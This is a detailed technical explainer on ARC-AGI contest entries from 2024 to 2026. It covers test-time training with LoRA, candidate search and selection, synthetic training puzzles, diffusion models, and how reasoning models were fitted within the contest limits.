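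Training billions of weights for every task would take too much time and memory. Teams therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. A model stores its weights in large tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA might train two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The thin tables hold 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the original. The rank in this example is 32, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Removing the thin tables restores the original model.

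Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) developed the contest system further in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. They trained for 64 steps on each task, with one altered copy per step, which took 51 seconds per task on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested the components separately with a smaller model in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Their full method solved 29% of 80 public evaluation tasks. The score fell by more than half without the altered copies, and by 38% when the model practised on each pair without the other pairs in its prompt.

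The score also fell by 24% when all the tasks shared one set of LoRA weights, which is the main argument for resetting the weights after each task. Every task has its own rule, so what a model learns from one is of little use for the next and may interfere with it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that training on some ARC-AGI-1 tasks helped little with others. In the same experiment, replacing the demonstration outputs with wrong ones eliminated the gain from test-time training, which shows that the model learns from the content of the demonstration pairs and not just their format.

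The ARChitects nevertheless shared weights in the 2024 contest, because they were short of time. As Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann explain in *The LLM ARChitect*, they split the hidden tasks into two halves, one for each graphics processor, and trained one set of LoRA weights on each half for four passes through the data. This took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. Separate training for each task had raised the score slightly in their tests, but not by enough to justify the extra time. (They describe a machine with two T4 processors, while the organizers list a single P100. Kaggle has offered its users both.)

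Four teams measured what test-time training added to their systems, including Barbadillo, the runner-up, in *Solution Summary*:

| Source | Test tasks | Without test-time training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Osman | private set | 13% | 39% |
| Franzen and colleagues | 400 public evaluation tasks | 18.3% | 44.5% |
| *Solution Summary* | private set | 11% | 33% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 80 public evaluation tasks | 5% | 29% |

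The gain was 22 to 26 points each time. It hardly depended on model size, since Barbadillo's model had half a billion parameters and Franzen's had 8 billion.

### The model and its vocabulary

The ARChitects chose Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, an openly available model from NVIDIA. The model had to fit into 16 GB of memory, so they stored each weight in four bits. It also had to handle at least 8,000 tokens at a time, enough for the larger tasks.

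A general-purpose language model has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens and often reads two or three digits as one token. It may then split two rows of the same length into different numbers of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which cells are in the same column. The team cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens: the ten digits, a line break, markers for inputs and outputs, and most letters. Each cell takes exactly one token. A 30-by-30 grid takes 930 tokens with its line breaks, so a task with three example pairs and one test pair of full-size grids needs about 7,440, just inside the limit.

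The program puts the alphabet in front of every task. The letters have no meaning in the puzzles, but the model does slightly better with them. The team suspects that the model learns to use these extra tokens as working space, but did not test this.

Before the contest, the team trained the model on about 368,000 examples. Most came from Re-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that generate new examples of the 400 public training tasks. The rest were altered copies of the public evaluation tasks and of ConceptARC, a collection of 176 similar puzzles. Another model, also trained on 200,000 puzzles from ARC-Heavy, a set that language models had helped write, scored 56.5% on the hidden tasks. That score would have put the team a point ahead of MindsAI, but the run finished after the deadline.

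### Searching for probable grids

The trained model writes an output grid one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The simplest approach is to always take the most probable token, but this produces only one grid, which an early mistake can ruin. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities gives more variety, but it often repeats grids and can miss a good one.

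The ARChitects used a depth-first search. The program follows one sequence of tokens, multiplying their probabilities as it goes, and abandons the sequence when the product falls below a cut-off. It then goes back to the last point where another token was possible and tries that token.

Suppose the model is almost certain of every cell except two. For one of them it gives 70% to red and 30% to blue. For the other, further down the grid, it gives 80% to green and 20% to yellow, whatever it chose before. The four possible grids then have these probabilities:

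| | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 56% | 14% |
| Blue | 24% | 6% |

With a cut-off of 9%, the search returns three grids. It abandons the blue and yellow grid at the second uncertain cell, without generating the rest. The search finds every grid above the cut-off and keeps only one sequence in memory at a time.

A 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells, so a candidate's probability stays above the 9% cut-off only if the model assigns each cell's value a probability of about 99.4% on average. The search therefore works only if training has led the model to assign very high probabilities to the values in most of the grid.

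The program searches up to 16 altered versions of each task, because a correct grid can be improbable in one orientation and probable in another. The model receives the grid row by row as a single sequence of tokens, so a horizontal line becomes a run of identical tokens, while neighboring cells in a vertical line can be as many as 31 tokens apart. Rotating the task by 90 degrees swaps the two. The program then reverses the alterations and merges identical grids.

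### Choosing which two grids to submit

A model trained on altered copies should find the correct grid probable in all of them. A wrong grid may look good in one version only. The program therefore calculates how probable each candidate is in several versions of the task and multiplies the results:

```
score(s) = P(T1(s) | T1(p)) × P(T2(s) | T2(p)) × ... × P(Tm(s) | Tm(p))
```

Here p is the task, s is a candidate grid, and T1 to Tm are the transformations, such as rotations or recolourings. P(T1(s) | T1(p)) is the probability that the model gives the transformed candidate when given the transformed task. The program submits the two candidates with the highest scores.

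Take two candidates, A and B, and three transformations. The numbers are invented:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Recoloured | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Reflected | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.373 | 0.350 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.042 |

Candidate A has the highest single probability and the higher average, but the product of its probabilities is only a seventh of B's. A might contain a vertical line with one cell out of place, an error the model detects easily once the line is horizontal. The program could submit both candidates if there were only two, but the search usually returns more (on average 9.3 per task with a cut-off of 9%), so the program has to rank them.

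Franzen and colleagues compared four ways of combining the probabilities on the public evaluation tasks. They solved 71.6% of the tasks when they used the product, 68.8% with the lowest probability, 66.6% with the average, and 63.5% with the highest.

They also give a mathematical reason for using the product. Let P be the true distribution over answers, Pj the model's distribution in version j, and Q the distribution that results from taking the geometric mean of the Pj and rescaling it so that it sums to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far a distribution is from the true one. Then

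```
KL(P, Q) = average of KL(P, Pj) + log Z
```

where Z is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. Z is at most 1, and equals 1 only if all the versions agree, so log Z is zero or negative. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the versions are on average, and the more they disagree, the more it gains.

The result shows that the product is better than picking one version at random, but an ordinary average of the probabilities has the same guarantee because KL is convex. It also doesn't show whether the product beats the best single version. The case for using the product instead of the average depends on the five-point difference in the experiment.

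### How much each step added

Franzen and colleagues added the steps one at a time and measured the score on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with two attempts per task. They did this for both the 8-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model.

| Step added | 8B model | Gain | 3B model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, two random samples | 18.3% | – | 14.9% | – |
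| Test-time training | 44.5% | 26.2 | 40.9% | 26.0 |
| One candidate from each of 16 altered versions | 62.5% | 18.0 | 52.9% | 12.0 |
| Selection by product | 67.6% | 5.1 | 59.5% | 6.6 |
| Depth-first search | 71.6% | 4.0 | 61.4% | 1.9 |

Much of this comes from the altered copies, which provide the practice questions in the second row, the variety of candidates in the third and the comparison in the fourth.

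The depth-first search helped mainly by saving time. Beam search, a standard method that follows several sequences at once, also reached 71.6% when it followed four. But it took almost 38 hours to produce its candidates, compared with nine and a half for the depth-first search, and used twice the memory. The team ran beam search with different software, which may explain some of the difference.

Lowering the cut-off further, from 9% to 0.5%, barely helped. The share of tasks with the correct grid among the candidates rose from 76% to 83.5%, but the share the program solved rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%. It now had almost 85 candidates per task to choose from and usually failed to pick the additional correct grids. By this point the program was limited by the model's ability to recognize a correct answer, which more searching would not improve.

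### Why the hidden score was lower

The final system in the 2025 paper solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks, 18 points more than the contest score of 53.5%. The average person in the New York University study solved 60.2% of those tasks.

Training on similar puzzles explains little of the gap between the system's scores on public and hidden tasks. The 2024 system scored 72.5% on 100 public evaluation tasks after training on the other 300, which may have contained related ideas, but the team got nearly the same result for the 2025 paper after training only on Re-ARC. The organizers believe that the hidden tasks are harder. The contest's time limit also forced the team to take shortcuts, such as sharing weights between tasks. Without a run of the full method on the hidden tasks, we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

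The team also tested the method on other puzzles. With the same settings, it solved 73.3% of ConceptARC. After additional training on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles, the smaller model solved 53% of 1,000 new ones. The product rule picked the correct Sudoku solution whenever it was among the candidates. However, a Sudoku solution is easy to check, unlike most ARC answers.

The system cost about two cents per task to run on a graphics card rented at 36 cents an hour. That figure excludes the 98 hours of training done beforehand on an H100, a much more powerful processor.

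In 2025 the team removed some of the shortcuts, according to Lambda's account of their later work. They trained separately on each task and had the search guess 16 to 32 tokens ahead, which made it 4.7 times as fast. This let them lower the cut-off from 17% to 7%. They also scored candidates in 32 altered versions instead of eight. The improved system reached 16.94% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in August 2025, which convinced the team that they needed a different kind of model. In 2026 Nguyen and Trinh still used the basic method in one part of their entry, with fresh LoRA weights for each task, a depth-first search and scoring under eight altered versions.

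### The runners-up

Barbadillo reached 40% with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and worked out the method largely from interviews with MindsAI. The ARChitects had a large model and little time to train it on each task, whereas Barbadillo trained a separate copy of the small model on each of the 100 hidden tasks, for about 300 steps each. In *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup* (2025), Barbadillo counted eight steps per task for each pass through the data when running the ARChitects' code. At that rate, four passes would come to about 32 steps. Larger models learned more from each step in Barbadillo's tests, but they were too slow for the time available.

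Barbadillo's system predicted each output 96 times from altered copies of the task and chose the most frequent answers. It combined these with the results of a public search program from the 2020 contest, submitting the first answer from each. The search program needed no graphics processor, so it could run in the background while the model trained.

Barbadillo's Omni-ARC entry was based on the idea that a model would understand the puzzles better if it learned several related jobs. In preparatory training, the model learned both to predict outputs and to invent new input grids for a task. In one experiment, adding the job of inventing input grids raised the share of public evaluation tasks solved by voting from 10.7% to 13.1%.

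Barbadillo also wanted the model to write programs that solve the tasks, and spent about three weeks writing solutions to 285 training tasks as examples. The model solved 5% of the public evaluation tasks, all of them similar to ones it had trained on, and at most one of the hidden tasks. All the programs in the final entry therefore came from the 2020 search.

A third experiment addressed the problem that limited the ARChitects, which was picking the correct answer from a list of candidates. Barbadillo trained a model to compare two candidates and choose the better one. On public evaluation tasks, the correct answer was among the model's top two choices 81% of the time, compared with 70% for voting. The method did not raise the score on the hidden tasks, possibly because a model behaves differently after test-time training, which the experiment did not include.

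The brute-force search that alijs entered matched Barbadillo's 40% without a language model. That score was 11 points above the best combination of the 2020 programs but below the 49% that those programs had solved between them. Test-time training alone was therefore not clearly better than a well-made search on this set. The ARChitects' lead also depended on doing everything else well, from the larger model to the selection of answers.

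## How did the 2025 winners reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2?

The best entry of 2025 used the 2024 winners' method with far more preparation. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, trained a model on roughly 100,000 puzzles that language models had written. During the contest run, they trained it further on each hidden task, as the ARChitects had done. The entry scored 24.03% on the private set, a large improvement over the 2.5% that the 2024 winner's program scored on ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A year later, four teams passed 85% on the same benchmark.

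### What made ARC-AGI-2 harder

An invented extension of the falling-cells task shows the kind of difficulty the organizers added. In it, a grey bar runs along one edge of the grid, and the cells fall towards the bar instead of always falling down. A small key in one corner pairs up the colours, and a cell that lands on another takes the colour paired with that cell's colour. The solver has to notice that the bar sets the direction and work out what the key means. It also has to drop the cells in the right order, because each cell's final colour depends on the cell that landed before it.

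The grids are bigger too. Nguyen and Trinh found that the median input has 361 cells in the public evaluation set and 100 in the public training set, which consists mostly of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. A larger grid gives a model that predicts the answer cell by cell more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each cell right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every cell right in 61% of 100-cell grids and 16% of 361-cell grids.

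*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 across all approaches. That probably understates the change, because many teams had already rebuilt their systems for the new tasks. The score of the 2024 winner's program, which was built for the old tasks, fell by a factor of more than 20.

### The ranking

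Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries between 26 March and 3 November 2025. The leaderboard column gives the highest known score on the semi-private tasks.

| Place | Team | Private set | Equivalent in tasks, out of 120 | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | 28.8 | 27.64% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% | 19.8 | 21.67% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | 15.2 | 15.42% |
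| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | 8.0 | – |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% | 7.8 | 11.94% |

All four teams with two scores scored between 2.8 and 5.4 points lower on the private set. Some loss is normal when teams submit many versions and keep the best, since the best version has usually had some luck with those particular tasks. The company Giotto.ai was in first place with 27.08% in a leaderboard snapshot that Chollet and colleagues published during the contest, but it is not among the prize-winners.

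### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were too slow for the contest machine in 2025, so NVARC used language models before the contest to write training puzzles. According to NVIDIA, the team worked in stages, breaking puzzles down into concepts and generating new puzzles with progressively stronger open models. The models wrote descriptions of the puzzles and the code that draws the grids.

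NVARC checked the puzzles by running their code. This catches programs that crash or produce something other than a grid, but it doesn't show that anyone could work out the rule from the demonstration pairs. In the falling-cells task, for example, a program might by chance produce three pairs with no 5s and a test input full of them. The code would run without errors, but a solver couldn't be expected to find the answer. Nguyen and Trinh found no mention in NVARC's description of a check for this, or of a check that two puzzles with different code have different rules.

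Their own generator tests whether a rule is new by running it on a fixed set of inputs and comparing the results with those of every rule already accepted. Each puzzle must then rule out up to eight similar rules and every rule that differs from the intended one in a single part. It must also be unsolvable by 12 crude methods, such as cropping the input or copying one of the demonstration outputs.

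NVARC published 103,000 synthetic puzzles. The team combined them with smaller collections, including Re-ARC and ConceptARC, into a training set of 104,539 puzzles, then expanded it to 3.26 million examples, about 31 per puzzle, by rotating, recolouring and otherwise altering them. Nguyen and Trinh put the synthetic share at about 90%, although 103,000 of 104,539 puzzles is nearly 99%. The lower figure may refer to the altered copies.

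### What the program did with each hidden task

NVARC used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model, and cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens: the ten colours, a line break and a few markers. The ARChitects' 2024 model had twice as many parameters.

Nguyen and Trinh describe how the released program handles a task. It attaches a fresh set of LoRA weights to the model and trains them on 128 altered copies of the demonstration pairs (eight orientations times 16 recolourings). It then presents each test input in 16 versions and runs the depth-first search on each, keeping grids to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. No version can therefore return more than five grids. Finally it turns the grids back to the original orientation and colours, and scores each one:

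```
score(s) = (versions in which the search found s)
           − (average of −log P(s) over 8 new versions)
```

P(s) is the probability that the model gives to grid s. When every candidate faces the same eight versions, the second term ranks candidates exactly as the ARChitects' product of probabilities does. The first term adds a vote. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| | Grid A | Grid B |
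|---|---|---|
| Versions in which the search found it | 9 | 4 |
| Average of −log P | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Score | 7.8 | 3.7 |

The 2024 rule would rank B first, because the model gives it a typical probability of 74%, compared with 30% for A. NVARC's rule ranks A first, because more versions of the task led to it. The program gets two attempts per input, so it would submit both. The choice of rule matters only when there are three or more plausible grids.

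The four processors each worked on separate tasks. With 240 tasks to finish in twelve hours, each processor had an average of 720 seconds per task. A task took between 517 and 1,371 seconds, including 193 to 870 seconds of training. The tight time limit helps explain the small model and the high cut-off.

### What each part contributed

The clearest evidence on NVARC's method comes from tests that Nguyen and Trinh ran on the semi-private tasks in 2026. The released model averaged 28.96% over four runs with the full method. They also tested it without test-time training, which adapts the model to each task, and without the search for answers, using a larger reasoning model to choose two of its candidate answers. That version scored 10.42%, so test-time training and the search accounted for nearly two thirds of the full method's score.

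The settings also affected the score. Training at a fifth of the usual learning rate gave 25.69%, and training for two passes over 160 altered copies, with a slightly lower cut-off in the search, gave 20%. Each score comes from a single run, and identical runs typically differ by about two points, so the first difference could be partly luck. The second is too large for that, so more training on the task evidently doesn't always help.

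NVARC's contest solution also included a Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises a draft answer. Its inventor, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the top paper award that year. A TRM scored about 7.8% on the public evaluation tasks but needed far more computing than the contest allowed. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), by Ronan McGovern, describes how to get around this limit by training the network on public tasks beforehand, for 48 hours on four H100 processors, and only fine-tuning it on the hidden tasks during the run. NVARC built its own improved version.

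The TRM probably added little to the final score, because it could help only on tasks the 4-billion-parameter model missed, and it solved few tasks overall. That model alone also later scored higher than NVARC had on the contest leaderboard.

That later model is the improved version NVARC released after the deadline. It scored 29.72% on the semi-private tasks, which is comparable to NVARC's leaderboard score of 27.64% but not to its 24.03% on the private set, where the tasks are different. The improvement is about two points, no more than the usual variation between runs. NVIDIA has given both 27.64% and 24.03% as NVARC's "public leaderboard" result, in two versions of the same announcement, but 24.03% is the private score.

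### Why the ARChitects changed their model

An improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system briefly led the leaderboard in July, but the team saw it struggle with some kinds of tasks, such as simulating a process or drawing diagonal lines.

The old model writes a grid from the top row to the bottom and can't go back. This is awkward in the falling-cells task, where cells pile up from the bottom. The first row depends on whether any pile reaches that high, so the model has to work out the rest of the grid before writing it. The old system did compare finished grids in several orientations, but only to choose between them, so it couldn't repair a mistake if every candidate had one.

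The team switched to masked diffusion. A masked-diffusion language model is trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text both before and after them. To produce an answer, it starts with every cell of the output grid hidden, fills them all in, then hides some of them and fills those in again. The team adapted LLaDA-8B, an open model of this type, to work on grids. An ordinary language model represents only each token's position in a sequence, so they changed LLaDA-8B's position encoding to include rows, columns and diagonals.

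The team's most useful discovery was a technique they call soft-masking. The model represents each colour and the "hidden" marker as lists of numbers, so they can be mixed. If the model gives a cell a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being blue, the program can feed back a blend of the two instead of picking one, with the hidden marker added on top. In training, the marker had always meant that a cell needed filling in, and adding it to every cell made the model revise its whole answer while still using its previous guess as input.

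The final program trained on each task for 128 steps and then revised its answer 102 times, in two rounds of 51 with a fresh start in between. Each revision used a different altered version of the task. On hard tasks the model tended to switch back and forth between a few answers, so the program submitted the two that had come up most often.

A diffusion model needs the size of the grid before it can fill in the cells. The team trained a second model to predict the size, and it was right about 85% of the time on the public evaluation tasks. When given the correct size, the main model solved 30.5% of those tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected score of about 26%, but the best entry reached 21.67% on the leaderboard and 16.53% on the private set. The team suspects it tuned the system too closely to the public evaluation tasks.

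The design still had room to improve. The ARChitects found soft-masking five days before the deadline, too late to train the model on its own earlier guesses, and they had to add tricks to keep its revisions stable. Only 17 of their 60 submissions used the diffusion model. Preparing it took 39 hours on eight H100 processors, about three times the computing used for the 2024 model, but it beat their improved version of the old design by less than five points on the leaderboard.

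### The other entries

MindsAI, which had the highest score in 2024, came third with a more elaborate version of its earlier approach. It competed together with Tufa Labs, which later won the 2026 contest on interactive games. According to Chollet and colleagues, the program trained on each task, combined answers from many altered copies of the task, and used new pretraining methods. It also used tokenizer dropout, which varies how a text is split into tokens so that the model doesn't come to depend on one split.

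After MindsAI, the scores drop by almost half. Barbadillo, runner-up in 2024, spent most of the year on a system that wrote programs and learned from its failures. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, calls the key step hindsight relabelling. Suppose the model tries to write a program that makes cells fall but writes one that shifts them left. The program is wrong for this task but correct for one in which cells shift left. The system changes the expected outputs to match and trains on the result, so even a failed attempt provides a valid example. With the same number of attempts per task, this method worked better than searching without learning. But the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so Barbadillo's 6.53% must have come from other methods.

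*Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports a similarly disappointing result. Trelis, which published both this paper and McGovern's, spent about three months having language models write Python programs for the tasks, as Ryan Greenblatt had done with GPT-4o. This approach solved two of the 120 semi-private tasks, a score of 1.67%. Trelis then turned to diffusion models and TRMs. A TRM fine-tuned during the run scored 6.67% with a far smaller network than the language models.

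Greenblatt's method needs a model that writes programs well enough to find the right one within the number of attempts allowed. In 2025, most of the models that fit on the contest machine weren't good enough. The attraction of writing programs is that they can be checked, but checking doesn't help if the model never writes a correct one.

Other teams arrived at much the same method as the winners. Podestà and colleagues, in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, used LongT5, the model MindsAI had started from in 2023, and encoded the tasks with a vocabulary of only 125 tokens. Their system trains on each task with LoRA and scores candidates across altered versions of the task, made by rotating and reflecting the grids and by varying the order in which the model reads the cells. They describe the result as closing the gap towards human-level generalization. That is generous, since the best contest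 entry solved 24% of the private tasks, while the people the organizers tested got 66% of the test inputs they attempted right.

### Reasoning or coverage?

NVARC trained its model on more than 100,000 puzzles before running it on the hidden tasks. This training may have made the model better at working out unfamiliar rules, or it may have covered so many rules that those in the hidden tasks were no longer very unfamiliar.

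NVIDIA's description of its method suggests that the language models that wrote the puzzles did much of the reasoning, and that the contest entry benefited from it. NVIDIA says the team moved the complex reasoning into preparing the puzzles, so that the final model only had to "recognize and adapt patterns". This is evidence against NVIDIA's presentation of the result as progress in reasoning on tasks that it says are impossible to solve through scale or memorization.

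Chollet and colleagues call the general problem knowledge overfitting. They argue that a benchmark with secret tasks can still be overfitted if those tasks are too similar to the published ones and a model has trained on a lot of similar material. They made this argument about commercial models, for which they could only infer what the training had included. The NVARC team published its training data, so nobody has to infer what it contained.

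The hidden tasks are still new, however. In *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of the research, lewish (2025) notes that a system fitted closely to the training tasks could score zero on the hidden ones, and concludes that some adaptation during the run is essential. NVARC's results support this, since its score fell to 10% when both adaptation and search were removed, so memorized puzzles alone would not have won the contest.

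An experiment by Nguyen and Trinh suggests that training on synthetic puzzles mainly teaches a model to solve puzzles like them. They trained NVARC's model on 36,000 puzzles generated by 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on real evaluation tasks it went from 9 correct answers out of 47 to 8. This fits with their finding that adding 95,993 synthetic tasks to a training set of 1,920 real ones did not improve results. That comparison favored the real tasks, though, because they included the 120 public evaluation tasks, which the organizers had matched in difficulty to the hidden ones.

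One weakness of these experiments as evidence about NVARC is that Nguyen and Trinh's puzzles look less like real ones. In their main collection, the output is the same size as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and every puzzle applies a single rule with its steps in a fixed order. They also trained on their puzzles a model that had already trained on NVARC's, so there may have been little room for improvement. The ARChitects had trouble making good puzzles too. They had a language model draw scenes resembling old video games and tried to build puzzles on them, but only one in 50 to 100 was new and interesting enough to keep, and the 150 they collected barely helped.

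NVARC's synthetic puzzles seem to have helped a lot. The closest comparison is the ARChitects' improved 2024 system, which used the same basic method with a model twice the size of NVARC's and scored 16.94% on the leaderboard, almost 11 points below NVARC. The ARChitects also trained on synthetic puzzles, from ARC-Heavy, so the difference came from NVARC's puzzles being better or more varied, along with whatever else NVARC improved. A direct test would train the same model with and without NVARC's puzzles.

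Coverage better explains most of what NVARC added in 2025. The model's ability to adapt to a new task during the run came from the 2024 method, and NVARC gave it a much broader set of rules to start from. Knowing more rules still helps with new puzzles, since people also rely on rules they have met before. But NVARC needed about 100,000 practice puzzles to reach 24% on tasks that the organizers chose because ordinary people can solve them without practice.

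## How did four teams pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026?

Open reasoning models were too slow for the contest machine in 2025, but by late 2026 they were beating everything from the 2025 contest. That change is the best-documented reason scores rose, and it accounts for results up to about 57%. There is much less evidence on how the top teams got from there to 85% and beyond.

### The ranking

ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026, as Faisal reports.

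| Place | Team | Private set | Equivalent in tasks, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% | 109.5 |
| 2 | Tufa Labs | 85% or more | at least 102 |
| 3 and 4 | – | 85% or more | at least 102 |

NVARC's winning score in 2025 was equivalent to solving about 29 of the 120 tasks, compared with about 110 for Chen in 2026. Faisal does not name the third and fourth teams or give an exact score for Tufa Labs. Chen and Tufa Labs also took the first two places in the interactive games contest, in the opposite order.

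### What is known about the winning systems

Faisal reports that the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes how Chen's system works. They don't identify its base model or training data, or say whether it wrote programs or predicted grids directly, or how it chose its two answers.

The contest rules narrow the possibilities a little, since Chen's program had to fit into the contest machine's 96 GB of memory. At four bits per weight, this memory holds at most 192 billion weights, and in practice fewer, because the model also needs room for intermediate results. Any language model in the system was therefore far smaller than that limit or heavily compressed.

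Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning (working with explicit rules or programs) and test-time adaptation. This would fit a system that writes programs and adjusts itself to each task. But the claim covers both contests together, and Faisal gives no experiment that separates the effects of the two methods.

Faisal does not describe Tufa Labs' system for the static puzzles either, but the team's entry for the interactive games, The Duck, offers a hint. ARC Prize reports that The Duck had Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, write code. Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and to the model's ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools made results worse. It is unclear whether the team took the same approach to the static puzzles.

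### How one entry ran a reasoning model in twelve hours

Nguyen and Trinh documented their 2026 entries in detail and measured many of the steps that led to their best score, 56.67% on the semi-private tasks. That score is well below the winners' but more than twice NVARC's 2025 result.

Most of that work used Qwen3.8-27B, which is newer than the model Tufa Labs ran but the same size. Its performance depends heavily on long reasoning. When ARC Prize tested it without the contest's time limit, it scored 42.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 1.5% with reasoning switched off. The higher score cost $0.45 per task, about twice what a contest entry can spend.

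Before using the model, Nguyen and Trinh had to fix a fault that sometimes made the software running it return an empty answer. This happened when the model produced its end-of-turn marker while listing the rows of a grid. In a test at a low reasoning setting, the fault affected 11 of 26 requests. They banned the marker during reasoning and then requested the answer separately, allowing only text that forms a valid grid. These changes raised the score on ten test tasks from 36.7% to 66.7%.

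The harder problem was deciding how long to let the model think. Nguyen and Trinh ran it twice on each of the 172 public evaluation inputs, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows how often it was right, depending on how much it wrote:

| Tokens of reasoning | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | 4 | 50% |
| 16,000 to 24,000 | 14 | 86% |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 27 | 78% |
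| 32,000 to 48,000 | 66 | 61% |
| 48,000 to 56,000 | 41 | 59% |
| 56,000 to 64,000 | 24 | 42% |
| Cut off at the limit | 168 | 8% |

Nearly half the attempts ran into the limit, and almost all of those were wrong. This is partly because the model uses more tokens on harder puzzles. But the cut-off clearly also loses some correct answers, since attempts that finish on their own are right 42% of the time even after 56,000 tokens.

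The contest's twelve hours allow only about 62,000 tokens per test input, which restricts how far the token limit on each attempt can be raised. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the score on the semi-private tasks was 26.81%. With a limit of 88,000 for every attempt, the program ran out of time and left some inputs unanswered, and the score fell to 18.89%.

Nguyen and Trinh then changed how they used the tokens. The program now starts one long attempt at every input before starting a second attempt at any of them, so no puzzle goes unanswered because another took too long. The software that runs the model also enforces the thinking limit itself. After each answer, the model writes a Python program, which can supply the second answer only if it reproduces the demonstration pairs. Such answers are usually right, although a program can fit every demonstration and still fail on the test input.

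They also trained the model, but their first attempt failed. They taught it to give the answer grid without reasoning, using 37,201 examples, 36,000 of them synthetic puzzles. After about 21 hours of training it scored 2.08%, hardly better than the original model with its reasoning switched off. NVARC's much smaller model does this same job well, but it trains again on each hidden task and searches through many candidate grids.

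In their second try, Nguyen and Trinh trained the model on its own successful reasoning. The model attempted the public training tasks and solved 89% of the inputs. They kept a chain of reasoning only if it led to the correct grid, ended before the limit, and contained no loops or phrases such as "best guess". They added some chains for public evaluation tasks, for a total of 1,036. The chains for evaluation tasks were about three times as long as those for training tasks, which suggests that harder puzzles need more reasoning.

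This training helped only slightly. With one attempt at each of the 172 public evaluation inputs, the original model solved 57 and the trained one solved 63, and the training data had included correct reasoning for about half of those tasks. Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of their progress to how they ran the model. Together, the changes raised the score on the semi-private tasks from 26.81% to 44.03%. The model did as well under the contest's limits as it had in ARC Prize's test without those limits.

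For their best entry, Nguyen and Trinh switched to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the fast 125-billion-parameter model that needs a lot of memory. To fit it in memory, they cut the number of experts, the specialized parts of each layer, from 512 to 384 and then to 296.

To decide which experts to keep, they first scored each one by multiplying how strongly the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, favours it by how large its output is. They then used records of which experts ARC training tasks activate, and protected the ones the model needs for writing programs. Choosing experts only by how often they were used lowered accuracy. The second cut and a more compact way of storing the working notes increased the space for those notes from 1.39 million tokens after the first cut to 1.96 million. With these changes and a tool that let it check its programs, the model scored 56.67%, or 68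 of 120 tasks.

### Two small systems

Two other 2026 entries got respectable scores without a large language model. One is a 76-million-parameter neural network that its developers trained from scratch, instead of starting from a model that had already learned from internet text. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69% on the contest leaderboard, but gives no details of its design or training.

Its score is high for a network of that size. The closest comparisons are networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and tested on the public evaluation set. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simplified version of the small network that won the top paper award in 2025, and reports 8.3%. The same paper mentions a deeper network, trained for twice as long, that reached 16% with a single attempt per input. Vakde's small model, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, scored 7%.

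Vakde's model shows how training from scratch can work. The program turns each pair of grids into a sequence of tokens and trains a new network on all the available puzzles at once, including the demonstration pairs from the puzzles it has to solve. Each puzzle gets its own list of learned numbers, which the network can use to represent that puzzle's rule. The rest of the network is shared across puzzles. Training takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. There is no evidence that the 76-million-parameter model works this way.

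The second system, AlexNot, contains no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* as an experiment to find out how much is possible without deep learning. Like Wind's 2020 program, it works by induction, but its rules don't have to reproduce every demonstration output. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, trading errors against complexity.

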